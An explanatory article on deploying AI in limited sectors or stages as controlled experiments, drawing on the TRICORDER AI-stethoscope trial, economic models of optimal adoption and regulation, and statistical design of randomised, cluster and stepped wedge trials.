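# Deploying AI in limited sectors first, as a controlled experiment

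## What it means to deploy AI in one sector first

Sector-limited deployment means allowing an AI system in one field, such as radiology or tutoring, while holding it back from others. This can be a precaution, since it limits how many people the system can harm. It can also be an experiment if some people use the system and comparable people do not. The difference in their outcomes is then evidence of the system's effects, which a government, hospital or company can weigh before deciding on wider use.

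In one British example, researchers led from Imperial College London randomly divided 205 general practices of the National Health Service (NHS) into two groups between October 2023 and May 2024. Clinicians in 96 practices received a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals and sends them to three algorithms, which check for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) and valve disease. The other 109 practices carried on as before. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 12 months, practices with the device had detected new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.02. Because that interval includes 1, which would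 mean equal rates, the trial found no detectable difference between the groups.

Six months earlier, the press had reported the opposite. As the biostatistician Thomas Lumley recounted in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the BBC and the Guardian covered a conference talk in August 2025, and the Guardian reported that patients examined with the device were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure and three times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. The trial had already ended by then, and only the analysis differed. The talk compared patients examined with the device to similar patients from the control practices, and it covered only about half of those examined because linked records weren't available for the rest. But clinicians don't choose at random whom to examine. Florian Klinglmueller, commenting under Lumley's post, pointed out that the examined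 patients were older and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease, which would lead to more heart diagnoses even without the device. Statistical adjustment can remove some of this difference, though nobody can be sure how much.

Comparing practices chosen by lot shows what happens when practices receive the device, which is what a health service needs to know when considering whether to buy it for all of them. The comparison is much weaker evidence against the algorithms themselves. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Imperial's own account of the trial, reports that use fell in some practices because the device added steps to the consultation and fitted badly with the electronic records. Clinicians carried out 12,725 examinations with it in practices with 701,933 registered patients, or fewer than two per hundred patients.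 At that rate, even an excellent detector would be unlikely to change the total detected by much.

### Four ways to limit a deployment

The stethoscope trial limited the device chiefly by place. A deployment can also have limits on its use, its users or its duration.

A limit by use restricts the system to certain tasks. *Grow as you learn*, guidance from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, advises regulators to begin with jobs such as triage and completeness checks, where staff can easily check the output, and to leave statutory decisions on approvals and enforcement to officials. A limit by place restricts the system to one city, one hospital or one set of practices. Under a limit by users, usually called a limited release, a developer gives a model only to selected people or organisations, regardless of how they use it. Under a limit by time, permission expires after a fixed period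 unless someone renews it.

The kind of limit affects what anyone can learn from the deployment. A limit by place leaves similar places without the system, which can serve as a comparison. A limit by use may leave no good comparison. If every radiologist in a country gets the tool on the same day, the only people without it work in other jobs, such as tutoring, and are too different to compare. When access is limited to selected users, they tend to be keen ones, who would probably have done well with any new tool. A limit by time alone allows only a comparison between before and after, so the effects of a bad flu season can be mistaken for effects of the software. Real schemes usually combine the four kinds of limit. Any of them can also proceed in steps, with a decision before each step to widen, hold or withdraw the system. This is usually called staged deployment.

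### What makes it an experiment

A limited deployment is an experiment when it has a comparison group, outcomes named in advance, and a decision rule that could block wider deployment. The comparison group consists of people, sites or sectors without the system, whose outcomes show what would have happened anyway. The choice of group can change the result, as in the stethoscope trial, which yielded "no difference" or "twice as many" depending on who was in the comparison group.

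Naming outcomes in advance stops the experimenter from picking the most flattering one later. The trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), set two main outcomes, the number of new heart failure diagnoses and how many of them came through hospital admission rather than the family doctor. Atrial fibrillation was a secondary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose at the end, atrial fibrillation would have looked more impressive, because the analysis of examined patients gave a ratio of 3.45 for it. They also based the trial's size on a rise in heart failure diagnoses from 0.62 to 0.79 per thousand patients a year. The published interval allows for a rise of 2% at most, so the trial is very unlikely to have missed a gain as large as the one they had hoped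 for.

The decision rule is the hardest of the three to get right, and the trial did less well on it. The protocol let a steering committee stop the trial for futility after 12 months if the main outcomes still showed no meaningful difference. It also listed remedies, such as repeat training, if practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month. Actual use works out at about 11 examinations a month over the year, which would not have triggered those remedies even though it was too low to change the result. These rules also covered only the running of the trial. The researchers meant their results to support recommendations on buying the device across the NHS, but the protocol doesn't specify a result that would lead the NHS not to buy it. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reported a plan to extend the device to practices in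 Wales, South London and Sussex before the randomised comparison had been published.

Even a publicly funded trial with a steering committee can fall short on the third condition, and an ordinary company pilot often lacks all three. The firm offers its product to customers who want it, asks them how they like it, and expands. ChatGPT's public release followed this pattern on a vast scale. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (Wang, Cooper and Eby, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, invited users to rate an answer with a thumbs up or down and to mark a second attempt as better, worse or the same. This is a sensible way to fix a product, but it provides no information about people who never used ChatGPT or about its effects on homework, and no number of negative ratings counts as a reason to withdraw it.

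The public also doesn't usually see the results of such pilots. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) observed in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that firms have used user testing mostly for product development and seldom disclose it. They added that observing how people use a deployed system rarely isolates the system's effects. Even careful public guidance has gaps. The New Zealand Ministry for Regulation wants pilots that "generate learning, not just demonstrate success" and that an agency can stop without disrupting its core work, but it does not mention a comparison group. An agency that followed this advice exactly would learn whether its staff can work with the tool, but not whether its backlog would have shrunk without it.

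### Where the idea comes from

Drug regulators have worked in this way for decades. A company first gives a new drug to a small number of people, mainly to learn what dose they tolerate, and then to a larger group of patients to look for signs that it works. It then runs a much larger trial in which patients are randomly assigned to the new drug or to a placebo or the existing treatment. After that, the regulator can refuse to approve the drug. The sequence and the power to refuse carry over to AI fairly well, but other features do not. A drug's formula stays the same from one phase to the next, while AI developers revise their models every few months. A drug also acts mostly on the patient who takes it, whereas a pupil's use of a chatbot also affects the teacher who must mark the essays and the classmate who wrote her own.

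In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger argue that every engineering project is already an experiment on society, because engineers build with incomplete knowledge and learn the results from the people who live with the product. Such projects normally lack a control group and the informed consent that a medical researcher would have to obtain.

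In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem of timing known as Collingridge's dilemma. A technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody can yet foresee which changes it needs. By the time its effects are plain, many people use it, and firms, habits and institutions have grown up around it, so change is slow and expensive. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which left very little time between the early stage and widespread use. Weidinger and colleagues made a related complaint that impact assessments carried out after the fact produce evidence too late to prevent harm or to keep society from locking itself into a harmful technology.

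A limited deployment is meant to get around the dilemma. The system is used enough for its effects to show, but by few enough people that withdrawing it remains practical. This works only partly, because some effects do not occur until nearly everyone has the system.

### Proposals for AI

Proposals specific to generative AI began to appear in the year after ChatGPT's launch. In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided safety evaluation into three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people interact with it, and how it affects the institutions and economies around it. They found that existing tests were concentrated in the first layer. Their recommended methods for the third included staged release and pilot studies. A business, hospital or public institution would adopt the system while researchers closely observed and interviewed the staff. They also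 raised the possibility of randomised trials comparing such organisations with others that used the system differently or not at all.

They named two weaknesses, and both still apply. The first is that results may not generalize. A pilot in one hospital may reveal a lot about that hospital but little about others, and a small experiment can mislead even about its own subject when mass adoption cancels the effect. For example, an AI writing aid might win more interviews for the few job applicants who have it, but if all applicants had it, the total number of interviews would stay the same. The second weakness is that a pilot realistic enough to be informative is itself a deployment, so it exposes people to the risks it is supposed to measure. Laboratory studies reduce that exposure, but their findings may not hold in ordinary use.

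Wang and colleagues worried instead that developers were assessing ChatGPT one user at a time and missing its effects on schools, courts and workplaces. Drawing on events of spring 2023, they proposed that developers test such systems with the populations likely to be most affected before opening access to everyone, with drug trials as the model. They noted that OpenAI's own researchers had seen the benefits of staggered release in 2019, the year the company released its language model GPT-2. Testing ChatGPT this way first might have caught a problem in schools. OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text two months after ChatGPT, and by the company's own figures it caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Teachers consulted before the launch could have told OpenAI that they would need a better tool sooner.

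Under the proposal, researchers would still decide which communities take part and on what terms, a limit its authors conceded. They also cited research suggesting that some marginalised communities may be more inclined to optimism about technology, which would affect how they report harm. Even a heavily affected group can therefore give unreliable accounts of harm, which is a reason to measure outcomes as well as ask for opinions.

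The proposal closest to the drug model is an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", which Samuel Hill suggested in *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* and named after the American public register of medical studies. Organisations would register each new AI product or major update and assess its psychological, ethical and social effects before release, through small pilots, simulations or longer studies. High-risk systems could go ahead only if they met thresholds set beforehand. This would supply two of the three conditions, since a public entry makes it harder to change the outcome being measured afterwards, and a threshold can block a release. Hill did not say who would set the thresholds, and did not call for a comparison group. The original ClinicalTrials.gov covers medical studies such as the stethoscope trial, so a chatbot for schools would not normally be registered there.

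### The main views

The case for testing first begins with the harm that mistakes could cause. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues suggested that regulation could limit automated decisions in certain high-stakes industries and government roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as the law requires trials of new medicines. They also favoured staged release because it gives society time to prepare its defences, a benefit that would remain even if nobody measured the results.

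The case for learning by wide release is that the public finds faults that testers miss. OpenAI's stated approach to ChatGPT was to "deploy, get feedback, and refine", and Weidinger and colleagues, who were not arguing for rapid release, acknowledged that new failures typically come to light once a system reaches the broader public. Wide release is a good way to learn when a developer can fix faults quickly and they do little harm, but not when the harm lasts or users cannot go back. In the first case, delay also keeps a useful product from people who want it. Economists have tried to model this tradeoff.

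A third view is that nobody should experiment on the public without its consent, however good the design. The stethoscope trial met this objection in a way that few AI systems could copy. The leadership of each practice gave written consent, and patients agreed verbally to the examination as they would to any other. An ethics committee accepted that the researchers did not need patients' consent to research, because the device already had regulatory approval for ordinary care. A general-purpose chatbot on trial in a school or a benefits office has no such approval, and the pupil or claimant may have no other school or office to go to. But the objection also applies to wide release. If Martin and Schinzinger are right, releasing a system to everyone at once is also an experiment on people who have not been asked for consent, with more subjects and no control group.

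## When a limited trial is worth its cost

A limited trial has drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. It delays a product that might have helped people outside the trial, and it exposes participants to the product's faults first. The trial may show whether wider use is safe, but that knowledge is useful only if it could change what a government or company does next. Since 2023 several economists have modeled these drawbacks and benefits mathematically. Some conclude that society should adopt AI slowly and others that it should adopt it quickly, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

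### Waiting while the risk becomes clearer

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may also bring a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. Nobody knows at the start whether it will. If it does, every sector still using the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that pupils learn less with them.

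Sectors differ in how much damage they would suffer, and the damage grows as the technology improves. As years pass without a disaster, people come to think one less likely. A planner acting for the whole of society should let a sector adopt once its potential damage lies below a threshold L:

L = a + (r − gN) × [(a − e^−q)/(m·l·h) − e^−q/(r − gO)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the slower-growth example |
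|---|---|---|
| a | output from the new technology, per unit of its quality | 1 |
| r | yearly rate at which the planner discounts the future | 0.04 |
| gN | yearly growth in the new technology's quality | 0.026 |
| gO | yearly growth in the old technology's quality | 0.02 |
| q | natural logarithm of new quality divided by old quality | 0 at first, rising by 0.006 a year |
| m | current belief that a disaster will come | 20% at first |
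| l | yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if one is coming | 0.05 |
| h | chance that a sector using the technology cannot switch back | 0.5 |

A sector that adopts the new technology gets extra output now, but each year it runs a risk of m × l × h that the disaster arrives and leaves it unable to switch back. By year 30 of the example, this risk is about 1 in 760, and the new technology is 20% better than the old. At those odds, the extra output justifies risking a loss of up to 125 units, where one unit is a year's output from the new technology. Losing the old technology for good accounts for 42 of those units. The other 83 can cover damage beyond what the new technology produces. Spread over all future years, they come to 1.16 units a year at the start. Adding the 1 unit that the technology still produces each year gives a damage threshold of 2.16 units. Acemoglu and Lensman assume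 that damages are spread evenly from 1 to 5 across sectors, so 29% of sectors fall below that threshold.

The same calculation for other years, and for a technology that grows by 3.8% a year, gives these results:

| Year | Belief in a disaster | Share of sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Share of sectors that should have adopted, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
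| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |

In the slower-growth case, no sector should adopt for the first 18 years, and all of them should have adopted by about year 43. This timetable depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Acemoglu and Lensman got the initial 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they assumed the range of damages. They also assumed that the new technology starts at the same quality as the old, so almost nothing is lost by waiting in the early years. If it started 50% better, about 12% of sectors should adopt on the first day, according to the formula.

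The last column shows the most surprising result. The first sectors adopt the faster-growing technology earlier, after about nine years, but from about year 22 it should be in fewer sectors than the slower-growing one. One reason is that damage grows along with quality, so a sector that cannot switch back faces damage that grows more quickly. The other is that fast growth puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of the total.

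Both reasons depend on damage being large and growing with the technology. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold damage constant in their online appendix, faster growth calls for faster adoption, as most people would expect. They argue that growing damage better describes many feared uses of AI, because a system that writes better also writes better disinformation. That seems right for deliberate misuse but less so for ordinary faults, since improving a booking system doesn't make it lose more appointments.

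In this model, firms left to themselves adopt too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. In one illustration, a firm counts only the square root of the damage to society, so damage of 4 counts as 2. With slower growth, 92% of sectors would then adopt by year 30, although only 29% should.

Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, and would then adopt early when it should adopt last. A uniform tax across sectors slows adoption but cannot change this order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a rule that lets sectors with damage below a cutoff choose freely and makes the others wait until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though the term usually means a scheme for testing products under a regulator's supervision, and their rule involves no testing. They prove that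 some combination of cutoff and date always improves on no regulation if firms ignore part of the damage. A short wait is enough for the proof, ending just after the first restricted firm would have adopted, and an endless wait would lower welfare.

This supports delay much better than it supports trials. In the model, the estimated probability of a disaster falls at the same speed whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. A planner who wanted only to learn could keep the technology out of the whole economy and wait. Starting with sectors where a disaster would do less damage produces some output and limits how much of the economy is exposed, but it is not an experiment because it provides no evidence about the sectors still waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this limit. They defend the assumption that learning does not depend on adoption by arguing that people can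 gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is everywhere, and they leave experiments in a few sectors to later work.

### Learning only by using it

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) assumes the opposite, that nobody can discover the harm without using the technology. Its model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so adoption by half the economy gives a 50% chance. The planner then decides what to do in the second period.

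A made-up example shows why this can favour speed. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, there is a 40% chance it also does harm of 3, and the second period counts for 0.9 of the first. A planner who could never learn whether AI is harmful would refuse it, because the average result is 1 − 0.4 × 3, a loss of 0.2 per period. But a planner who can withdraw the technology should adopt it everywhere. The first period loses 0.2 on average and reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 60% chance that it is harmless and brings its benefit again in the second period, which is worth 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, today, so the total is a gain of 0.34.

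More generally, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below (1 + v)b/(d + vb), where b is the benefit, d the damage and v the weight on the second period. (Gans's 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but his proof gives a plus.) With the invented numbers, the limit is 49%, compared with 33% for a planner who cannot learn.

With the same numbers, a small trial is not worthwhile. If a tenth of the economy adopts AI, the average loss in the first period is only 0.02. But if AI is harmful, the trial has only a 10% chance of showing it, so a clean result would lower the planner's estimate of the probability of harm only from 40% to 37.5%. That is still above 33%, so the planner would refuse to expand whatever the trial found, and the 0.02 would be lost for nothing. A trial would have to cover a quarter of the economy before a clean result could lead to expansion,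 and even then full adoption would be better. When withdrawal is possible, the best choice in Gans's model is always full adoption or none.

If adopters cannot go back, the planner has reason to keep part of the economy from adopting at first. Suppose the chance of harm is 30%, low enough that a planner who could not learn would adopt everywhere. Gans's expression for total value is then highest when about 59% of the economy adopts in the first period. The rest can stay out if harm appears. He compares these cases with what he calls lab learning, in which evidence arrives without adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table shows how each case changes first-period adoption, relative to the choice of a planner who cannot learn. In the table, an optimist expects the benefits to exceed the harm on average.

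| How people learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans thinks lab learning works for products that behave in the lab much as they will in the world, such as medicines and building materials regulated by codes. He trusts it less where AI changes how people behave. For example, generative AI might discourage students in the short run by making assessment harder, but help them later through personal tuition. A lab study would detect the discouragement and could delay a product that was beneficial overall.

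The case for speed weakens if harm is slow to appear. In the model, one period of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and withdrawing it then causes no loss. Gans himself casts doubt on both assumptions in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a commentary for a general audience. He describes the concern that social media damages children's mental health and says that no simple regulation could fix this now that the platforms are everywhere. He recommends small-scale experiments to find harm while it is still possible to limit the damage. The advice is sensible, but the reversible version of his model never supports a small experiment. Such an experiment is justified only if the first users reveal more than their proportional share of the information about harm.

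### How many people to include

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, builds that assumption into a model of a single developer and a population of N people. Each user benefits from the AI system, but each person's use also does some harm to everyone else, for instance by spreading false information. If the developer first releases the system to n people, the chance of getting useful information is (n/K)^a, where K is the number of users that makes useful information certain and a is an exponent between 0 and 1. The smaller a is, the more the earliest users reveal. After the first period, the system can be released to everyone or withdrawn.

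If the benefits already exceed the harm on average, the best course in this model is to release the system to everyone at once. A test is worth running when release looks harmful on average but could turn out to be safe. The best number of test users is then

n = K × (a·R·N/K)^(1/(1 − a)), up to a maximum of K.

R is the benefit-cost ratio of information. The numerator is the expected gain per person from making the later decision with information, weighted by how much the future counts. The denominator is the expected net harm from one more test user, weighted by how much the present counts.

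In an invented example with a population of 1,000,000, a test with 100,000 users would be certain to produce information, and the exponent is 0.5. Society's R is 0.02, so the formula gives a test of 1,000 users, with a 10% chance of producing information. The developer's R is 0.1, because it bears only a little of the harm to others and also expects less harm than society does. It would choose a test of 25,000 users, with a 50% chance of producing information.

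Let one unit be the expected net harm from one test user. The information is worth 0.02 × 1,000,000, or 20,000 units, to society. A test of 1,000 people causes 1,000 units of expected harm and has a 10% chance of producing the information. That chance is worth 2,000 units, so society comes out 1,000 ahead. The expected harm and benefit are equal at 4,000 users, so in this example only a trial smaller than that is worthwhile. The developer's test of 25,000 people causes 25,000 units of expected harm for information worth 10,000 on average, which is much worse for society than running no test.

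Guerreiro and colleagues leave out fixed costs, such as paying people to monitor the results. Without those costs, a test of some size is always worthwhile in their model when release looks harmful on average, because the very first users are so informative. In the example, any fixed cost above 1,000 units would exceed society's gain, and the best policy would be not to test. They acknowledge that with fixed costs some systems would get neither a test nor a release.

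That last assumption is reasonable for common faults, which a few hundred users may be enough to reveal, but not for rare ones. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, there is about a 10% chance that at least one case will occur among 1,000 users and an 18% chance among 2,000. Doubling the number of users nearly doubles the chance of detection, much as in Gans's model, so the advantage of starting small largely disappears. The formula also leaves out the quality of the test, so 1,000 users are treated as equally informative with or without a comparison group.

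### Why a tax does not fix the problem

Economists' usual remedy for harm to others is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm, which makes whoever causes it take it into account. Guerreiro and colleagues show that charging for harm after it happens would work in their model if developers and regulators had the same beliefs about the risk. But a developer that believes its system is safe expects to pay little and deploys anyway. Limited liability makes this worse, because the developer cannot pay more than it has.

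If the regulator charges in advance for the harm it expects, the right charge depends on the developer's own beliefs, including how valuable it thinks the test will be, and the regulator cannot observe these. If it asked, developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they were. If it set one rate per user for all developers, it could get the test size right only on average. Suppose a second developer in the invented example has an R of 0.05, so it would choose to test 6,250 people. A rate high enough to reduce the first developer's test from 25,000 people to 1,000 would generally leave the second developer with a test of the wrong size.

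With a direct limit, the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic each developer is. Suppose it caps the test at 1,000 users. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and bears less of the harm than society does, so all of them would like a larger test and all run one of exactly 1,000. When the results come in, the regulator approves general release or orders withdrawal. Required testing followed by an approval decision produces the best possible outcome in the model, which a single tax rate per user generally cannot. The strictness of the limit matters more than whether it is called a tax or a rule. The paper notes that a tax that took all the revenue of any developer who departed from the right number would work as well.

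The result depends on a very capable regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues judge welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so the regulator is right by definition when it disagrees with a developer. It must also know K, the exponent and R, which no one has estimated for a real AI system. The result also assumes that both sides see the same test results and that the developer cannot hide an unfavourable one. The regulator must be willing to refuse approval, and the economists warn that dominant firms may shape regulation in their own interests. Firms can also limit a release voluntarily. The paper's example is Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic's restricted release of a model in April 2026.

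### Limits that change as evidence arrives

Developers often know more about their systems than regulators do. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who cannot see what the developer is learning and doesn't know how quickly it learns, or whether it is learning anything. They find that the rule with the best worst-case result has the developer pay a fixed fee to take part and nothing more as the project grows, up to a hard quota. Growth can mean more research, larger models or a wider rollout.

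Because there are no further charges, the developer is free to respond to bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same evidence, so if the developer decides to stop, the regulator would also want it to stop. The quota deals with what they call weak optimism, where the developer is just confident enough to continue but the regulator would stop.

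Weak optimism can lead to very large losses. Suppose, in an invented version of one of their examples, that the developer gains 1 for each unit of expansion if the technology is safe and loses 1 if it is harmful. The regulator has the same gains and losses, but in the harmful case it also loses 0.01 times the square of the number of units. If both think there is a 55% chance of safety, the developer expects to gain 0.1 from each further unit and never wants to stop, while the regulator would stop at about 11 units. At 100 units the developer still expects a gain of 10, but the regulator expects a loss of 35. Each step without an accident can make the developer slightly more confident, just enough to continue, until a rare but enormous harm occurs. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner also becomes more confident with every quiet year but, unlike the developer, counts all the damage.

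A permanent quota would also block good technologies. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore extend the model to a regulator who learns too, and show that the quota should then rise or fall with the regulator's own beliefs and should not rise just because the developer has become more confident. Of these models, this one is closest to staged deployment, and it gives the regulator a strong reason to have its own experts and evidence. A trial with public results would be one source of that evidence.

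The drawback of this rule is that it holds a developer with excellent private evidence to the same quota as one that is merely hopeful, because the regulator cannot tell them apart. This includes cases where the regulator would let the first developer continue if it could see the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that nobody can undo expansion, because people do not forget how to build a technology. The quota can therefore only prevent further expansion.

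### Seeing harm early and reversing it

The models differ most on whether people can see harm early and undo it, and AI systems differ in the same way. Doctors who tired of the AI stethoscope could go back to the old instrument. A small test suits a device like that, provided its faults are common enough to show up. The writing aid for job applicants is a harder case because, in Guerreiro and colleagues' terms, K is close to the whole population, so a small test will reveal little about the effect of mass adoption. A chatbot in schools may do harm that takes years to appear, by which time teachers will have rebuilt their courses around it. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution applies here, but if the harm comes only from use, waiting may not produce the evidence they count on.

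"Irreversible" also has more than one meaning. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector that has adopted AI may or may not be able to go back. In Gans's model, everyone who has adopted it must continue, but the planner can still stop everyone else from adopting it. Guerreiro and colleagues represent an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. Information then has no value, so the regulator permits or forbids the system without a test.

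In many real decisions, a limited trial can be useful even if it permanently harms some participants. If 1,000 pupils became permanently dependent on a chatbot, a ministry could use that finding to keep it away from a million others. The harm to those pupils would be a strong reason to keep the trial small, and perhaps an ethical reason not to hold it. But if harm spreads beyond the participants, for example because one of them copies the system and passes it on, limiting the number of users protects nobody. The only choice left may then be whether to permit or forbid the system.

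The people who run a trial have some control over whether it can be reversed. Gans argues that governments should look for ways to make AI adoption easier to reverse, through changes to institutions and infrastructure. A hospital, for instance, can keep its staff practised in the old method and refuse a contract that would be expensive to leave. These precautions cost money even if no one ever needs them, so they should be counted in the trial's cost. In the invented example with a million people, the best test brought a net gain of 1,000 units, so a small amount of spending on precautions would make it not worth running.

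## How a phased rollout becomes a valid comparison

The models of Gans and of Guerreiro and colleagues account for how many people use a system, but what anyone learns depends at least as much on who goes without it. If a government allows AI in one sector first, the sectors still waiting are usually a poor comparison. Radiology and tutoring, for example, share few outcomes apart from wages, and radiologists' wages might fall because of a hospital budget cut unrelated to AI. Data on ten thousand radiologists would not solve this, because the same cut affects all of them, so each sector counts as a single case in the comparison.

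Two radiology departments, one with the tool and one without, can be compared on the same outcomes and face much the same budgets and staff shortages. A sector-limited deployment therefore usually needs some sites within the chosen sector to wait for the tool. Comparing sectors makes sense mainly when AI has spread so far through one of them that nobody there is unaffected. Even then, researchers would need several sectors with AI, several without, and years of earlier data showing that outcomes in the two groups moved together.

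### Randomising individuals

The simplest design is to decide at random whether each person gets the system. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to build a virus. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked through a set of tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

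The comparison is fair only if people stay in their groups and in the trial. Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as not completing the trial. On one task, growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But random assignment no longer determines who is in that second comparison. If participants who struggled were less likely to give up when they had AI, for instance, the people who remained in the two groups would differ in ability.

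Participants also knew which group they were in, because a chatbot has no convincing placebo. Someone denied the tool may try harder or lose interest. The design assumes that one person's access does not affect anyone else, which is doubtful when people share a classroom or compete for the same jobs.

Many trials are too small. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which required about 75 people per group. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and there were so few successes that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with a large benefit, a large handicap or no effect.

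A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

Here p is the rate of the outcome without the system and q is the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of a false alarm if the system has no effect and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. By this formula, detecting even a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as the biology trial had.

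Harms are often rarer, and the changes that matter are smaller. Suppose 2% of patients suffer a serious medication error, and an AI tool raises this to 2.5%. In a health service with ten million patients a year, that is 50,000 more errors. To detect this increase, the formula gives a sample of about 13,800 patients per group, or 27,600 in all. Detecting an increase half as large would take nearly four times as many.

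### Randomising whole sites

Randomising individuals is often impractical. A teacher cannot easily use an AI marking tool for only half a class, and a doctor who sees an AI system's advice on one patient may remember it when treating the next. Evaluators can instead randomly choose which schools or clinics get the system, as was done with general practices in the stethoscope trial.

This takes many more people. People at the same site share staff, managers and a neighbourhood, so their outcomes tend to be similar and each extra person adds less information. The within-site correlation, r, measures this similarity. It is 0 if people at a site are no more alike than people at different sites, and 1 if everyone at a site has the same outcome. With m people per site, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many people, a factor called the design effect.

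With 200 people per site and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5. The medication trial would then need about 68,800 patients per group, spread over about 344 sites. The table shows the results for other site sizes.

| People per site | Design effect | People per group | Sites per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.98 | 27,300 | 547 |
| 200 | 4.98 | 68,800 | 344 |
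| 400 | 8.98 | 124,000 | 310 |
| 1,000 | 20.98 | 289,700 | 290 |

Adding people at the same sites soon stops helping. Even with unlimited numbers at each site, the trial would need about 276 sites per group. A pilot that compares one hospital with another has only one site per group, and adding patients can't make up for that. With only a few sites, chance can also put most of the poor or overcrowded ones in one group. Researchers can reduce this risk by sorting sites into similar sets and randomly assigning the sites within each set.

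The trial would need 688 sites in two groups of 344, more than three times the number of practices in the stethoscope trial, and few pilots will have nearly that many. A smaller trial can instead count a more common warning sign, such as near misses, the errors that staff catch in time. If near misses rose in the same proportion, from 10% to 12.5%, about 62 sites per group would be enough. This works only if near misses and actual harm rise together. Otherwise the organisers should accept that their trial can detect only large harms, and they shouldn't treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety in their decision rule.

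### When nothing goes wrong

Some harms are so rare that a trial may not record a single case. By the rule of three, if n people use a system and none is harmed, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is because, if the harm rate is p, the chance that none of the n people is harmed is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one case.

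After 1,000 users without an incident, the rate could therefore still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 people harmed if a million used the system. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 users without an incident. For the same reason, a driverless car must cover many miles before a clean record is strong evidence that it is safe.

The rule assumes that somebody notices every case. If only half are noticed, the limit doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that users are independent, so 1,000 patients at one hospital provide less reassurance than 1,000 patients spread over many. And it works only for harms that people can recognise as caused by the system. Heart attacks happen with or without AI, so researchers still need a comparison group to tell whether a system causes more of them.

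### Starting sites in random order

When every site will eventually get the AI system, an agency can still compare sites by having them start one after another in random order, which is called a stepped wedge trial. Brown and Lilford (2006) reviewed 12 such studies in *The stepped wedge trial design*. They recommended the design for interventions that are likely to do more good than harm, or that an organisation can't deliver everywhere at once. AI rollouts often meet the second condition, because an agency has a limited number of people who can install the software and train staff.

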